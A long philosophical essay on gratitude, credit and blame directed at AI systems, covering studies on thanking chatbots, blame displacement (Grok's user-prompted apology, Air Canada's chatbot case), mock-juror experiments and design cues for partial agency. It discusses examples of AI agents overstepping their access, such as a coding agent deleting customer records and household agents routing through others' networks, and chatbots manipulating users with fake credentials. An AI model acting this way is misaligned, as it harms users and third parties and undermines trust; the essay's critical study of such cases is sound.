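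People thank chatbots for different reasons. *To Thank AI or Not to Thank* (2025), which examined a debate on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, found people who thanked AI by reflex, people who thought good manners required it, and people who wanted to return a favour. The most common reason among supporters of thanking AI was the hope of better results. The evidence for this is mixed. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) reports that polite prompts improved answers by up to 11% in English, while assertive ones worked better in Spanish. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the research, finds no stable relationship between tone and performance. Of these motives, only returning a favour looks much like gratitude to the machine, so a designer can't tell from logged thank-yous whether users have misunderstood the product.

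### What the second note claims

The phrases in Max's second note suggest that the conditions for gratitude are met, much as the first note did for blame. "The whole night" and "a slog" suggest hardship, but a program that has run for ten hours is no more tired than one that has run for ten seconds. "I wasn't going to let you down" suggests loyalty, as if Max could have abandoned the manager and chose not to. Companies also suggest loyalty in their marketing. Helton (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, notes that Replika describes its core product as an "AI best friend".

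"I love working with you" is a sentience cue as well as a gratitude cue. When people say something like "happy to help", they make the other person feel less indebted by implying that the help was no trouble. The same kind of phrase from an AI system may leave a user feeling less indebted while still persuading her that the system wishes her well. A designer who checked only whether users felt indebted would miss the cue.

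Several philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold that a benefactor can lose the claim to gratitude by demanding a return or using a past favour to make someone feel guilty. The favour starts to look like a loan. Suppose a user cancels her subscription to a companion app, and the app reminds her of all the nights it "stayed up" with her. Even if the app were a person, that message would weaken its claim to her gratitude.

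Requests for thanks may nevertheless work. *Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?* tested a chat program that offered some users a ready-made grateful reply, others a reply that merely acknowledged the answer, and others no suggestion. Those who used the grateful reply reported that the chatbot had followed their instructions and made an effort, and they became more willing to use chatbots often. The chatbot had already written its answer when they thanked it, so thanking it seems to have changed how they saw that work. A company could therefore use a button to create an impression of effort without ever claiming that the chatbot made any. The paper recommends its findings to designers who want to build lasting relationships between people and AI, but under the extended policy those findings are a reason to leave the button out.

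*Struggle Premium* (2026) found that visible signs of effort moderately raised people's opinions of AI-made art, though human work kept its advantage. But neither study measured gratitude. No experiment seems to have given people the same help with and without a sentence like "it was a slog" and asked whether they felt they owed the system anything.

### Whether thanking a chatbot is beneath you

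Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* that treating a chatbot as a moral agent can wrong the user herself. They understand dignity as a standing that people have towards one another, which lets them make claims on others and makes them answerable in turn. When you sincerely thank someone or apologise to them, you recognise their standing, and this kind of respect depends on their being able to recognise yours. Chatbots lack the moral and rational capacities to do so. A user who treats one as a fellow moral agent therefore defers to something that can't respect her in return, which van der Rijt and colleagues regard as a subtle failure of self-respect.

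One of their examples is Incitatus, the horse that the emperor Caligula is said to have planned to make a consul. The horse intended no insult, but a senator who had to pay his respects to it would still have been humiliated.

Van der Rijt and colleagues regard pure commands to a chatbot as innocent, so by their standard most of the Claude users whom Shao and colleagues counted as blunt did nothing wrong. Asking for advice is riskier, because we normally treat an adviser as someone who can deserve praise and gratitude. Phrases like "I'm sorry" and "happy to help" encourage users to respond as they would to a person.

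The natural reply is that saying thanks is a harmless habit. It does use some electricity. In *Small Talk, Big Impact*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) ran 10,000 conversations ending in "thank you" through a fairly small language model and found that each reply used 0.245 watt-hours on average, enough to power a 5-watt bulb for nearly three minutes. Larger models use more, but the amount is trivial for one user.

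The Wall Street Journal column makes a stronger claim, that the habit is good for you, and cites experiments in which people who performed five small acts of kindness a week became happier. Those experiments weren't about chatbots, which gain nothing from kindness. A little evidence also suggests that treating machines as human makes people treat each other worse. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites work by Kim and McGill, in which people who watched a robot dance were more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers than people who watched it move objects. But watching a robot dance is very different from typing "thanks", so neither finding settles whether the habit does good or harm.

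The dignity argument is harder to defend when people thank something that can't reciprocate. A mother who thanks her baby for handing her a spoon doesn't lower herself, and neither does a blind man who thanks his guide dog. Van der Rijt and colleagues could answer that the baby will one day be able to return her respect, but this doesn't apply to the dog. They also consider the comparison with thanking a toaster. Unlike a toaster, a chatbot replies, which may encourage the user to keep treating it as a person. Even so, many users who thank a chatbot are no more confused about what it is than people who thank a toaster.

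The case of Incitatus is humiliating because the senators would have been under pressure to defer to him. The argument is therefore strongest against products that put users under similar pressure, such as a customer-service bot that won't continue until an angry customer apologises, or a companion that acts hurt until its user thanks it. It is a weak objection to thanking an AI out of habit. For the extended policy, this means the fault lies in the cue rather than in the user's manners. The argument also identifies a harm that doesn't depend on the user spending money or excusing a company from blame.

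### Credit is harder to earn than blame

Giving someone credit means judging that something good was their doing, whether or not you benefited. There is nothing wrong with crediting Max, the agent, with finding the right backup in the way one might credit a metal detector with finding a ring. Moral credit and credit for an achievement require more than this.

People who work with AI must do more to deserve gratitude or credit than to deserve blame. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry*, point out that carelessness is enough to make someone responsible for a bad result, whereas deserving credit for a good one takes effort or talent. Generative AI reduces the effort a person needs to put in, so it should reduce the credit she earns but not the blame she risks.

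In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,802 people in Britain (448), the United States (463), China (603) and Singapore (288). Participants read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin either wrote the post by hand, generated it with a standard language model, or used a model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

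Robin received 19 fewer points of credit in Britain, 25 fewer in the United States and 12 fewer in China for using the standard model than for writing by hand. (A programming error made this comparison unusable in Singapore.) Blame did not change significantly in the United States or China, and it rose by 11 points in Britain. Participants in every country also gave Robin more blame than credit, but they did so even when Robin used no AI, and Earp and colleagues caution against comparing the two scales directly. The fall in credit without a matching fall in blame is therefore better evidence for the asymmetry.

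Personalising the model restored most of the credit. Robin got about as much for using a model trained on Robin's own writing as for writing by hand, although the differences in China were less clear. Participants seem to have credited the work that went into the earlier posts. One Singaporean woman said that the output was Robin's own and "not statistically derived from the masses". Her remark implies that other people's work lay behind the standard model's post.

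Participants rated only Robin, so the results don't show who, if anyone, received the credit that Robin lost. One American man thought the model "did all of the work". But *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI advice in bail decisions, found that people blamed AI and human advisers to a similar degree, and suggests that they may find it inappropriate to praise a machine. If so, some of the credit may disappear. Earp and colleagues call this an achievement gap, in which AI-assisted work does some good but nobody can claim it as an achievement.

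Users feel some of this loss of credit themselves. In *Timing Matters* (2025), writers who used a language model from the start gave themselves less credit for their ideas than those who first thought alone (average ratings of 3.4 and 4.3). *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes people who use AI as "losing on both sides" because they take full responsibility for the result but share the credit with the system.

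Other people may punish users for relying on AI. Participants in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) gave up some of their own money to destroy, on average, 36% of the earnings of people who had relied entirely on a language model for a task. They were also suspicious of people who said they hadn't used one. Users therefore have a reason to hide a model's contribution to their work, while a company may have a reason to exaggerate it.

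### Who goes without thanks

Max could restore the records only because a colleague had set up nightly backups three years earlier, but the note doesn't mention him. Thanking Max takes nothing away from the colleague, since gratitude, unlike the fault that Nguyen and colleagues' jurors divided, doesn't have to add up to 100%. The colleague loses out because the note describes the rescue as Max's work, and the manager never thinks to ask who made it possible. The plain report's phrase "from Monday's backup" at least gives her a reason to ask.

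Even if she thanks her whole team for their hard work, he may not feel very appreciated, because she can't be specific about work she doesn't know he did. The University of Colorado Boulder's *The way you say 'thanks' matters at work* (2025) describes research suggesting that people are more likely to feel appreciated when thanks are thoughtful and specific.

The person who receives the help may also lose something. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026), people learning to program spent about 28% more time on their work when they believed a human teaching assistant had reviewed it than when they believed an AI had, even though the feedback took equally long to arrive. They may have felt that another person had seen and valued their work. If so, a product that puts its own name on a tutor's comments could reduce both the thanks the tutor gets and the student's motivation. The experiment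 measured only the effects on learners.

It is less clear what the user owes to people further away. Somebody who answered a stranger's question about recovering lost files, on a forum that later became training data, meant to help whoever read the answer. Gratitude to her seems fitting, even though she never imagined a chatbot would pass her answer on. Telech, in the article on how gratitude grows, requires more than a causal link between good will and a lucky outcome, but her hope of helping strangers plausibly meets that requirement. A novelist whose books a company copied without asking didn't mean to help the user, so she may be owed credit or payment, but hardly gratitude. Engineers and the annotators paid to rate a model's answers fall somewhere in between, because philosophers disagree about whether people deserve gratitude for doing their jobs.

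No study seems to have measured whether thanking a chatbot makes users less likely to thank colleagues, or whether hearing a system claim to have made an effort makes users care less about how a company treats its annotators or the writers whose work it used. Both effects are plausible, but for now the case for them rests on argument.

Users are contributors too, since companies use their ratings and corrections to improve products. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) found that feedback tools rarely showed explicit appreciation for this effort. Some displayed only "feedback submitted" or a check mark that faded. Participants appreciated a short thank-you message, and most liked its tone.

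## What blaming a machine does to human accountability

A manager who feels sorry for Max, the coding agent, wastes some sympathy, but if she blames Max for deleting the customer records, she may lose the chance to hold the people responsible to account. Somebody gave the agent access to the live database, and somebody else sold an agent that overreaches when its tests fail. While she is arguing with Max, neither of them has to explain their decisions. This is blame displacement, a shift of blame from the people responsible for a system to the system itself. Misplaced sympathy can also hurt other people, as when a stranger drowned while a passenger rescued ASIMO, but it doesn't usually help a wrongdoer escape accountability.

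### An old worry about computers

In 1992 Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn warned against designing computers to look like agents. They argued that computers cannot be moral agents, and that people who treat them as agents may lose sight of their own responsibility for what the computers do. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum included blaming the computer among the barriers to accountability. When a bank clerk blames a wrong charge on "computer error", the customer gets an explanation of sorts and tends to stop asking questions.

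Killoran and Park (2026) point out in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that the worry took shape when an investigator could usually find a bug and trace its effects. Nobody can do that reliably with a large language model, but Killoran and Park don't think this makes responsibility unclear. Investigators can seldom trace every cause of an air accident or a drug's side effects, but they can still identify who made which decisions about design, testing and use.

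Voinea, Register and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about companion chatbots in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), by comparing them with novels and video games. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported a rise in suicides among young men, but Goethe could not change the ending in copies already sold. Game developers can update their products, and so can chatbot companies, which can also put topics off limits and monitor how people use the product. Voinea and colleagues therefore hold the companies morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harms, even though no company controls every sentence its chatbot produces. If they are right, people who blame the chatbot are usually overlooking someone who is responsible.

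### Grok's apology

In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, generated and posted a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. A later post on Grok's account began "I deeply regret an incident on Dec 28, 2025". It described the image as a breach of ethical standards and possibly of American law, attributed it to a failure in safeguards, and said xAI was reviewing the matter.

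Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that the text came from a user's request and that xAI had not posted it. It also found no official acknowledgement of the problem on the accounts of Grok, xAI, X's safety team or Musk. The post contained nearly everything an injured person might want from a company, including an admission, regret and a promise to investigate, but nobody who could keep that promise had made it.

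Many outlets nevertheless treated the post as a response. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* said that Grok had "independently taken some responsibility". *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (2026), from the newsletter *The Present Age*, collected other examples. Newsweek's headline said that Grok "Apologizes", and CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the issue, though Engadget put "apology" in quotation marks. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". CBS News received the same reply.

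The newsletter argues that these headlines shift blame away from the people who designed Grok, and that they should have focused on the automatic reply instead. This is plausible, because "Grok apologizes" gives a hurried reader the impression that whoever was responsible has answered for what happened. But this case doesn't show how much blame shifted. Ars Technica still led with xAI's silence, and French officials still reported the content to prosecutors.

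The confusion also worked against xAI. CBS News quoted Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, an American organisation that campaigns against sexual violence, criticising the company for calling the cases "isolated". Apart from his own use, the word appears in the article only in a post from Grok's account. He seems to have treated a phrase generated by the chatbot as a statement by the company.

For a designer, the sentence about xAI's review is arguably worse than the expression of regret. The regret misleads people about what Grok is, but the promise of a review suggests that people are dealing with the problem, which readers had no way to check. Nobody at xAI needed to plan this, since a user asked for the apology. But a company can decide whether its chatbot will publicly post first-person apologies for the company's failures on request.

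### An airline and a statute

Companies sometimes try to shift blame to a machine. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him that he could book a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay, and he took his case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In its 2024 decision, the tribunal said that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected the idea and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

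Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, describe Air Canada's argument as an attempt at "agency laundering", in which a company distances itself from an outcome by attributing it to an algorithm. The tribunal was characterizing what the airline had argued "in effect", so Air Canada may never have put the point so bluntly, but the attempt failed either way. A judge can reject this argument when a company makes it openly, but no judge reviews the impression that an apologetic message leaves on a customer.

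California has since ruled out one version of the argument. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else, possibly the user or the victim, was also at fault. So the law's effect depends partly on where jurors put the blame they would otherwise have given the AI.

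### Where the jurors' blame went

Nguyen and colleagues tested almost exactly this in the mock-juror experiment mentioned earlier. Their 199 American participants all had at least a bachelor's degree. They first learned a simplified legal definition of fault, under which an act counted as fault only if a careful person wouldn't have done it, the harm probably wouldn't have happened without it, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four stories in which a victim lost $100,000.

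| Story | What happened | Judgments giving the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan made fake recordings of an influencer crying for help, one with AI and the rest with other software. A scammer played one of them to her husband, who paid the ransom. | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignored the warning on an AI diet plan and also fasted, as a friend had suggested. | 9.5% |
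| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, and strangers later got long passages out of it. | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI to fix his slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records from their shared server. | 37.1% |

The AI was blamed mostly in the two stories where it had plainly contributed to the harm. It was also blamed in about one in six judgments of the kidnapping scam, although there was no evidence that the scammer had used the AI's recording. Across all four stories, it was found at least partly at fault in 97 of 389 judgments (25%).

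Participants who blamed the AI differed in how they viewed the company behind it. The participant who gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data would not blame the company separately, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". This person's reasoning displaced blame from the company to the AI. Another gave the AI 35% of the fault for the same deletion but added that the AI could only delete files if the company's settings allowed it to, and so treated the AI's fault as a reason to look at the company.

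When the jurors had to divide the fault again without the AI, they often didn't give the company all of the AI's share. They gave some of it to the user but not the victim in 31 judgments, to the victim but not the user in 23, and to both in 17. Of the judgments that simple scaling couldn't explain, 13 moved blame towards the user, 10 towards the victim and 3 towards both.

The juror mentioned earlier moved the AI's 15%, and some of the company's own share, onto the editor and the author who lost his book deal. That change could reduce the author's compensation. Suppose that he loses compensation in proportion to his own fault and that the company and the editor each pay only for theirs. If the company had taken over the AI's 15%, the author could have collected $55,000 from the company and $35,000 from the editor. Under the juror's second answer, he was entitled to $30,000 from the company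 and $45,000 from the editor. If the editor has no money, the author would get $30,000 instead of $55,000.

Blaming a user for a machine's failure fits what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In her account, the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs blame for its failure, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Blame shifted onto a machine can therefore end up with the person using it, who may have had little say in how it worked.

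However, the experiment had no comparison group that never saw the AI on the form, so it can't show that users and victims received more blame than they would have otherwise. Participants also saw their earlier percentages each time they answered again, which may have encouraged them to adjust the old numbers rather than think afresh. And some did pass the AI's fault to the company. One wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

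Nguyen and colleagues propose that when a company and a user have both been careless with a generative AI system, the two should be jointly and severally liable. The victim could then collect the whole award from either, and so would be protected if the user can't pay.

One objection is that jurors who knew about the rule might invent a little fault for a blameless company so that the victim gets paid. To test this, the researchers taught some participants this rule or another with a similar all-or-nothing threshold, and showed them what each percentage would mean in dollars. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who learned rules without one. Jurors apparently don't change their judgments much to secure a payout. But the remedy wouldn't help a victim whom jurors blame directly.

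This is also a problem for AB 316. When a court stops a company from blaming its AI, it is not telling the jury to hold the company responsible for what the AI did.

### When people blame the company

Some people blame the company behind a chatbot rather than the chatbot itself, even without the law requiring it. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 participants eleven conversations, each with a manipulative and a neutral chatbot reply, and asked who was responsible for the manipulation. In one conversation the chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor. Twenty-two participants blamed the company, eight blamed the model, two blamed the user and two blamed nobody.

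When a chatbot posed as a counsellor and gave a fake licence number, most participants blamed the company, even though this is about as strong an accountability cue as a designer could add. They were more divided when the chatbot listed academic references that appeared to be fabricated. Thirteen blamed the model, eleven the company and two the user. One reason may be that a company has an obvious motive to make its product look qualified, whereas an invented reference looks like a malfunction. If so, whether people can see a motive may affect whom they blame more than how human the chatbot seems.

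Shi and colleagues also found that participants who noticed a manipulation and thought it deceptive often blamed deliberate design. Those who missed it, or took it for normal chatbot behaviour, were more likely to blame the model or the user. Only half the participants noticed the manipulation in a conversation full of flattery, and six said the user was responsible, one because users "just blindly trust" the model. A product whose manipulation is subtle enough can therefore shift blame onto its users, even without an apology or persona.

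Disclaimers may have a similar effect. One participant held both the model and the company responsible but thought that a disclaimer put the company "in a grey area". A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is meant to correct users' impressions of the product, but it may also persuade them that they accepted the risk.

These results are compatible with the mock jurors'. Nguyen and colleagues wrote their stories so that careless users and victims shared the fault, whereas the imaginary users in Shi and colleagues' conversations had mostly only asked a chatbot for something. The participants were also mostly young, and they were reading about manipulation in an interview, where it is easier to remember the company than in the middle of a conversation with a friendly counsellor.

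### Whether there is only so much blame

Nguyen and colleagues' form made the shares add up to 100%, so any points given to the AI were unavailable to anyone else. But blame doesn't have to be a fixed total. If two people push a stranger's car off a cliff, each is fully to blame, and neither becomes less so if we learn that a third person helped. When Carro and Lagnado's participants rated an AI and its user on separate 100-point scales, the two averages in one group added up to more than 100.

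Blaming a subordinate can even increase what a superior owes. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two because the law attributes an employee's fault to the employer. The total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold, above which a single defendant can owe the whole award. If the jury had overlooked the employee, the employer would have stayed below that threshold. Blaming an AI could have the same effect when people regard the AI's fault as the company's, as the juror who mentioned the company's settings did.

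Attention is more likely to be the scarce resource. A customer has perhaps one evening when she is angry enough to write a complaint, a news story has one headline, and a manager has one meeting about the database before the next problem arrives. A customer who spends that evening arguing with a chatbot might agree, if asked, that the company was entirely to blame, but never complain to it.

If people blame the machine mostly because they don't think of the company, questionnaires are a poor way to measure this, since a form that lists the company as an option reminds people of it. The effect could be larger outside the laboratory, but it could also be smaller, because people who have lost real money have a strong incentive to find out who can repay them. No experiment seems to have tested whether people complain to the company less often after a remorseful message from a chatbot than after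 a plain one. Such an experiment would provide the most direct evidence for or against the worry that blaming a machine shields the company.

### Reasons to blame a machine anyway

Blame might do some good even when it isn't a fitting response. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that we have a pro tanto reason to blame AI systems, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. They list the benefits of blame for people and ask which would remain if its target were an AI.

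They reject retribution because they see no good in making the guilty suffer and doubt that blame could hurt an AI. They think blame might improve an AI's behaviour if developers trained the system on it. A well-programmed machine might even respond to criticism better than people do, since it wouldn't try to shift the blame.

The other benefits depend less on the machine. Suppose a self-driving car prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. Pedestrians who condemn the car can start an argument about how cars ought to drive, protest that their lives matter, and show bystanders what they value. None of this requires the car to understand them. Altehenger and Menges point out that people still condemn slaveholders and Nazis who died long ago.

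A cooler response can also count as blame on Scanlon's view, which treats blame as revising a relationship. If a program that draws up staff rotas starts neglecting that work to look for bargains online, its users may stop relying on it, and on this view they would be blaming the program.

Blaming the innocent is usually considered wrong because it is unfair to them, but Altehenger and Menges think this objection doesn't apply to AI if blame can't harm it. They accept the worry that blaming AI could let companies escape accountability. They reply that their reason for blaming AI can be outweighed, that sometimes no human is to blame, and that sometimes the real culprit isn't there when a victim needs support. They imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. A diner who snaps at the robot shows the people it ignored that she is on their side.

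The comparison with the dead shows that blame can be worthwhile even when its target can't hear it. But blame fits slaveholders because they were responsible agents. The car never was one, so the comparison doesn't show that blaming it can be worthwhile.

The diner doesn't have to resent the robot either. She can tell the neglected customers that their treatment is disgraceful and ask for the manager. She would respond more slowly, though, since she can get angry at the robot before finding out who programmed it. People can also stop using the rota program without blaming it, as they would a leaking kettle. The extended policy concerns emotional blame and doesn't rule out abandoning a faulty product.

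Altehenger and Menges discuss the reasons people have to blame. A pedestrian's reason to shout at a car doesn't give the manufacturer a reason to fit the car with a sorrowful voice. The manufacturer most deserves her protest, and it would be designing the car to receive that protest instead.

#### Blame as evidence

Killoran and Park are firm that an AI system can't be responsible, but they defend a different benefit of blaming one. They think institutions dismiss blame too quickly as scapegoating when they could treat it as evidence of what went wrong. They sort people's complaints into three kinds. Complaints of ignorance ("I don't know how it works") suggest that a system is too opaque. Complaints of diminished control ("I couldn't change what it decided") suggest that it has taken over decisions that people should be able to make or reverse. Condemnation ("it should never allow that to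 happen") suggests that it has broken a shared norm, which may call for more than a technical repair.

The main example is a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families of deceased patients allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company kept using it despite knowing it had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made every coverage decision. A relative who is furious with the algorithm is angry at something that can't be held accountable, but her complaint that nobody could overrule it is still worth investigating.

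Killoran and Park have not tested their scheme, and an institution could file complaints under the right heading and do nothing about them. They also don't discuss that blame is useful evidence only if the product has not distorted it. If an agent writes in its notes that it panicked, users will complain about the panic when the real fault was an overly broad permission, and a charming enough apology may stop them from complaining at all. So anyone who values blame as evidence has a reason to want accurate accountability cues.

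#### The wish to punish

People may also want to see the machine punished. Ungless and colleagues review research on this and call for more. In studies by Lima and colleagues, participants said they wanted to punish AI systems for harm, but they doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deterrence and were mostly unwilling to grant the systems assets or independence. In an older experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, people gave up some of their own reward to reduce the reward of a computer that had cheated them, and later recognised that money meant nothing to it.

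The legal scholar Christina Mulligan argues that victims can't simply choose to get satisfaction from something other than the apparent cause of their suffering. Ungless and colleagues fear a "satisfaction gap", in which a court punishes the developer, or nobody, and the victim still feels that justice hasn't been done. If so, compensation from the company may not satisfy the victim either.

Mulligan's word "apparent" matters here. A victim who sees a chatbot as a wrongdoer may be dissatisfied when only the company pays, but she has less reason to be if she sees it as the company's faulty product, just as few people want to punish the brakes after a crash. The chatbot's design influences how she sees it, so a first-person apology may help create a demand for punishment that no court can meet. The satisfaction gap is therefore partly an argument for the extended policy.

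### Whether a reporting channel would do as well

If blaming a machine does some good, designers can ask whether something less misleading would do the same. Ungless and colleagues suggest giving people a structured way to direct ridicule and other social sanctions at an AI system, which could improve its training data, though they note that nobody knows whether users would find it satisfying. Another option is to direct complaints to a person. For example, a button beside every reply could send the conversation to a named employee, who would have to answer within a week, and the company could publish a summary of the complaints.

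| What blame can do | Blaming the machine | Reporting to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system | Only if somebody collects the blame and acts on it | More likely, since the report contains the details |
| Start a moral discussion | Yes, among bystanders | Yes, with someone who can give reasons |
| Protest | Yes | Yes, and someone can acknowledge it |
| Show solidarity on the spot | Yes | Poorly, because a report is private and slow |
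| Reveal what went wrong | Roughly | In more detail |
| Satisfy the wish to punish | Perhaps for a while | Unknown |

On paper the channel does better in most rows and keeps attention on the company, but it works only if people use it. According to the lawsuit, UnitedHealth counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. If the allegation is true, the company profited from how seldom patients used their formal way to object. Public anger is easy to express and can reach regulators without passing through the company that caused it. A channel under the company's sole control would have the same weakness as the appeals, so an outside body should probably receive the reports as well.

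Blame has its clearest advantage in showing solidarity, but the diner can be rude to the robot waiter and still report the restaurant. The extended policy leaves her free to do both, because it limits only what designers may do to invite her anger.

Grok's posts happened to include a channel of this kind. Besides the line about "urgently fixing" the problem, one post linked to CyberTipline, where people can report child sexual exploitation. The link involved no claim about what Grok felt or what xAI was doing, and anyone who followed it could send a report to people able to act on it.

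## Matching signals to partial, uncertain or hidden agency

Many AI systems meet some of the conditions of responsibility but not others, so a designer who follows the extended policy needs to consider each condition separately. The conditions are control, knowledge, response to reasons, a grasp of moral demands, good or ill will, and lasting identity. Under the matching rule, a design should signal that a system meets a condition only to the extent that it does. Max, the coding agent, chose its own steps, so its notes may make that clear. Nothing suggests that Max cared about the customers, so its notes shouldn't express regret.

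Nobody seems to have stated the rule in this form. Ladak and colleagues' advice to designers comes close, but it treats moral agency as a single quantity. Schwitzgebel and Sebo point out that people can be right that a being matters but wrong about one of its needs. The matching rule applies the same idea to responsibility.

### Why one level of humanlikeness is not enough

Two AI systems can each meet half of the conditions for responsible agency without meeting the same half. If a designer tried to follow the extended policy with a single setting for how human a system seems, she might give both the same signals, such as a first name but no face, and mild expressions of regret.

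*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes one such system, the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, and the law would recognise its acts only if they carried its digital certificate. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp to avoid causing harm, even if none of the AIs running it cares about the law, because damages would take money and computing power that it needs for its goals. An A-corp would therefore last and respond to penalties, but nothing in the plan gives it a grasp of moral demands. The coding agent is almost the opposite, since it responds to a wide range of reasons but lasts only as long as its job.

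Giving an A-corp and a coding agent the same medium level of humanlikeness would give each a first name and mild expressions of regret. Under the matching rule, neither would express regret. The A-corp would make it easy for people to find and sue it, and the coding agent would show its reasons while it worked.

An AI system can meet some of the conditions for responsibility without the others, at least in the thinner versions that users mostly see. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) list possible criteria for treating an AI as a person, including reasoning, autonomy, persistent identity and the ability to make and keep promises. They argue that the first three, in the senses that matter to law and philosophy, already include morality, so a system with all three can inherently be held responsible. But they also describe a thinner kind of agency, which requires only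 intelligence, ways to affect the world and stable goals. They suggest that lasting identity may be easier to establish for a robot whose own hardware holds its memory and does all its thinking, and which nobody can back up. A robot vacuum cleaner built that way could keep the same identity for years without ever understanding moral reasons.

As a partial remedy for misleading humanlikeness, Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest giving systems that might matter morally a mix of familiar and strange features, such as a face and voice with a shifting, amorphous form. The mix would remind users that the system's interests may differ from theirs, though they admit it might repel people. It would be too vague to guide blame, because a customer who can tell that an agent is odd still can't tell whether it will remember her tomorrow.

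### An agent with reasons but no past

While the coding agent is working, a manager can give it a reason to stop, and it will often stop. When the job ends, only its logs and notes remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains that, for John Locke, we can justifiably hold someone accountable only for acts that belong to a self to which her present consciousness extends. The coding agent lacks this continuity of consciousness. Alexander and Simon add that promises also depend on lasting identity, which they judge language models don't have because one model runs as billions of short-lived, overlapping instances. A persona can behave consistently across those instances, but they don't think this is enough for accountability.

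A user can mistake a familiar character for a familiar individual. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) is about how people recognise an AI's character without re-identifying any one individual. It cites work that distinguishes six things an AI self could be, among them the model's weights, a single instance, a lineage and a character. On one account it discusses, a change of model breaks the AI's continuity even if the user's on-screen conversation continues.

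An AI agent's name may not lead to anyone. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 whose AI agents speed up its internet connection by using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. Three months later, the FBI visits. Something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised one of the routes, but nobody claims it, and some of the other AI agents no longer exist. The householder would be helped more by what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, a link from each AI action to a human in charge, than by a name.

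Jeff Sebo's *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) argues that we can be responsible for acts we did not perform, and that even if each agent lasted only a few seconds, we would still be responsible for most of what we have done. If that is right, the manager could perhaps hold this morning's instance of the coding agent responsible for what last night's instance did. But a person's later self inherits her memories, her body and the people who expect her to put things right, while a fresh instance may inherit only a way of speaking. If it reads the log, it learns about the deletion as a new employee would from handover notes, and we would find it odd if the new employee asked for forgiveness. So the agent can appropriately explain its reasons and accept correction during the job, but it shouldn't apologise for last night or promise to do better next week.

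Future AI systems may have too much identity rather than too little. In *New book in draft! Humanlike*, Schwitzgebel expects our ideas about how to treat persons to fail, perhaps catastrophically, when AI systems can divide, merge and back themselves up. If an agent broke a promise and then split in two, both copies would remember breaking it. Until we know whether the victim should expect one apology or two, designers can't know how to signal the system's identity accurately.

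### When experts disagree

Experts may also disagree about whether a system meets a condition at all. Schwitzgebel and Sebo advise designers to convey that uncertainty rather than make users confident that the system has some middling status. They suggest, for instance, training language models to answer questions about their moral status by explaining why it is uncertain.

Rights raise the same difficulty. Schwitzgebel, in *Debatable AI Persons*, imagines an AI system called Billy that has a 15% chance of deserving the full rights of a person. If Billy's rights were proportional to that chance, a rescue worker might choose one human over six Billies but seven Billies over one human, and Billy's vote would count for 15% of anyone else's. Schwitzgebel thinks that patchy rights, meaning full rights in some domains and none in others, would be more workable, although he would prefer that nobody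 created Billy.

Percentages work even less well for blame, because the strength of an emotion can't represent a probability. Mild resentment fits someone who certainly did you a small wrong, not something with a 15% chance of having betrayed you and an 85% chance of being a faulty program. But a designer who made Billy sound faintly remorseful would be inviting mild resentment. The matching rule is closer to patchy rights, since it lets a system signal some conditions fully and others not at all.

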